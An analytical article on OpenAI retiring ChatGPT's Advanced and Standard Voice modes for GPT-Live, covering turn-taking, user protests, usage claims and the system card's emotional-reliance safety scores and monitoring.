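On 10 November, OpenAI announced that it would remove both older modes, Advanced Voice and Standard Voice, from the voice settings on 11 December. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT’s Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026) reports that the company wanted to simplify access to voice and concentrate on improving GPT-Live. OpenAI had planned to retire Standard Voice in September 2025 but kept it after users objected.

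The change affects people differently depending on which mode they use and what they use it for:

| Feature | In the older modes | From 11 December |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the end of a turn | Standard let users hold a button while speaking | Live relies on the model's judgment and spoken requests to wait |
| Full written answers read aloud | Standard read the text model's reply word for word | GPT-Live composes what it says |
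| Audio recordings | Standard deleted them after transcription unless the user had agreed to share them | Live keeps them for 30 days |
| Custom GPTs | Advanced worked in them | Advanced no longer does |
| Live video and screen sharing | Available through Advanced | Still available through Advanced, for now |
| Earlier voice conversations | Saved in the chat history | Still there, and users can continue them with Live |

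InternetUA's *Мінус два режими* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, is the source for the row on custom GPTs. It also says that some business customers will switch later, including those that work under FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services.

Because OpenAI is keeping Advanced for video, someone who points a phone camera at a broken tap and asks for help will still get the turn-based model, which tends to reply at pauses, even after Advanced has left the menu. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*, notes that OpenAI gave no date for moving these features to GPT-Live. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI also hadn't explained how people would open them once the Advanced option was gone.

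The gain is easier to see in ordinary voice conversations. Sunny K S, in *ChatGPT Is Killing Two Voice Modes. Why Is It Betting on Live?*, gives the example of someone who asks for weekend plans and then interrupts with "We need somewhere indoors." GPT-Live can take in the new detail while it is still speaking. Standard and Advanced could stop for the same remark, but they handled it as a new turn.

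OpenAI supported its decision by saying that voice use had nearly doubled since GPT-Live's launch and that nearly everyone who used voice in ChatGPT was using the new model. Sunny K S points out that the company didn't define "usage". It could mean people, conversations or minutes, and a doubling of minutes might come from the same people talking for longer.

Neither figure shows that people prefer GPT-Live's turn-taking. OpenAI had made GPT-Live the default on 8 July, so most people would have been using it in November even if they had no preference. OpenAI also added voice features in the meantime. On 23 September, for example, it let Live use plugins and brought voice to the part of ChatGPT that creates documents and works in a browser. The increase is consistent with people liking GPT-Live, but the default and the new features could explain much of it.

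"Nearly everyone" can also leave out a large number of people. InternetUA cites an OpenAI figure of more than 150 million users of features such as voice and dictation. If 100 million of them held voice conversations and 1% of those had stayed with an older mode, the retirement would affect a million people.

The visible protest was much smaller. TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* describes a small but vocal group complaining on Reddit and X. In the petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), the founder of a Reddit community with more than 1,100 members asks OpenAI to keep Standard alongside Live. The reasons given include "clear turn-taking without unwanted interruptions", detailed answers, familiar voices and predictable pacing for people with accessibility needs.

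OpenAI built GPT-Live to interrupt less, and it may do so less often than Standard's automatic detection did, but still be less predictable than Standard's button. A person who holds down the button knows that ChatGPT won't speak until they let go. Some of these users may also count an "mhmm" in the middle of a sentence as an unwanted interruption, although the petition doesn't mention acknowledgments.

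OpenAI has acknowledged that some people may find the move difficult. According to EconoTimes, the company says it is working on fuller answers, better continuity between conversations and more personalization. Fuller answers would address an old complaint about losing Standard. None of these changes would restore users' control over exactly when their turn ends.

### Emotional reliance

Engadget's writer was most impressed by how quickly the thought of talking to an AI faded. This is a sign that the turn-taking works, but it is also why a more humanlike listener raises concerns about emotional reliance, an unhealthy dependence on an assistant for comfort or company. A well-timed "mhmm" makes people feel listened to, whether or not the model has understood them. Meyer reviews research that links quick replies in human conversation to stronger feelings of connection. A lonely person might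 come to prefer a listener that is always available, never gets bored and rarely cuts in.

The protests over Standard Voice complicate this argument. The petition's organizer asks supporters not to describe ChatGPT as their spouse, romantic partner or only companion, and not to say that they can't cope without a particular voice. The organizer evidently expected some people to write such things. If some users were that attached, they became so while using a mode that took about five seconds to reply and never said "mhmm" while they were talking. Humanlike timing would then not be necessary for emotional reliance, though it could still make reliance more common or stronger.

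OpenAI tested GPT-Live-1 for emotional reliance before launch. According to the system card, it scored 0.82, compared with 0.88 for the model behind Advanced Voice, where a higher score means safer responses. OpenAI calls this a slight regression that is not statistically significant.

The test used recordings of voice conversations that people had agreed to share. OpenAI removed personal details, transcribed the audio, generated each model's response and graded it for safety. Because OpenAI chose difficult cases, in which Advanced Voice had not yet given ideal responses, a score of 0.82 doesn't show how often GPT-Live encourages reliance in ordinary conversations.

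If the scores are the share of acceptable responses, GPT-Live-1 failed 18 times in 100 and Advanced Voice 12 times, which is 50% more failures for GPT-Live-1. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test was too small to show whether GPT-Live-1 is worse. The system card doesn't give the number of recordings. With 100 for each model, the 95% interval for the change would run from a drop of about 16 points to a gain of 4. A six-point drop would have been significant with more than about 270 recordings for each model, so the test probably used fewer.

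The choice of cases makes GPT-Live-1's lower score a little more worrying. A test built around one model's weak spots should normally favor a different model, whose weak spots are elsewhere, but GPT-Live-1 still scored lower. However, OpenAI reports no such drop for GPT-Live-1 mini, which is also full-duplex, so listening while speaking is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a second test, which used artificial recordings of difficult cases, both new models did at least as well as their predecessors.

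More importantly, the test doesn't measure the feature that raises the concern. It grades a response to a recorded request, and OpenAI describes no scoring of laughter, acknowledgments or the timing of speech. It also can't show how talking with GPT-Live every evening for six months affects a person. Measuring that would require following users over time and comparing them with similar people who used a turn-based mode or none.

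OpenAI's red teamers, testers who try to provoke harmful behavior, also looked at emotional reliance. They began before the models had any safety training, and their early findings led OpenAI to prioritize emotional reliance, along with self-harm and sexual content. After two more rounds of testing, OpenAI concluded that its fixes were robust. The system card gives no figures for this work.

OpenAI says that after launch it applies the same monitoring, review and enforcement to GPT-Live as to its text models, and that this lets it measure how common problems are in real use. These measurements could answer some questions the pre-launch test leaves open, particularly if OpenAI compared people's conversations before and after they moved from Advanced Voice. They would be most informative if they covered heavy users separately. A Plus subscriber can talk to Live for three hours in any 24, and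 subscribers to the $200 Pro plan have unlimited time, subject to safeguards against abuse.

When the safety systems detect potentially unsafe content during a conversation, they can also steer GPT-Live's reply or cut it off, play a spoken safety message, or show sources of support as text. In higher-risk cases they can end the call. If they cut off a reply without a spoken message or text, the user may think GPT-Live has mistaken a noise for an interruption. An unnecessary cut-off could feel much ruder than a badly timed "mhmm" to someone describing a painful experience.
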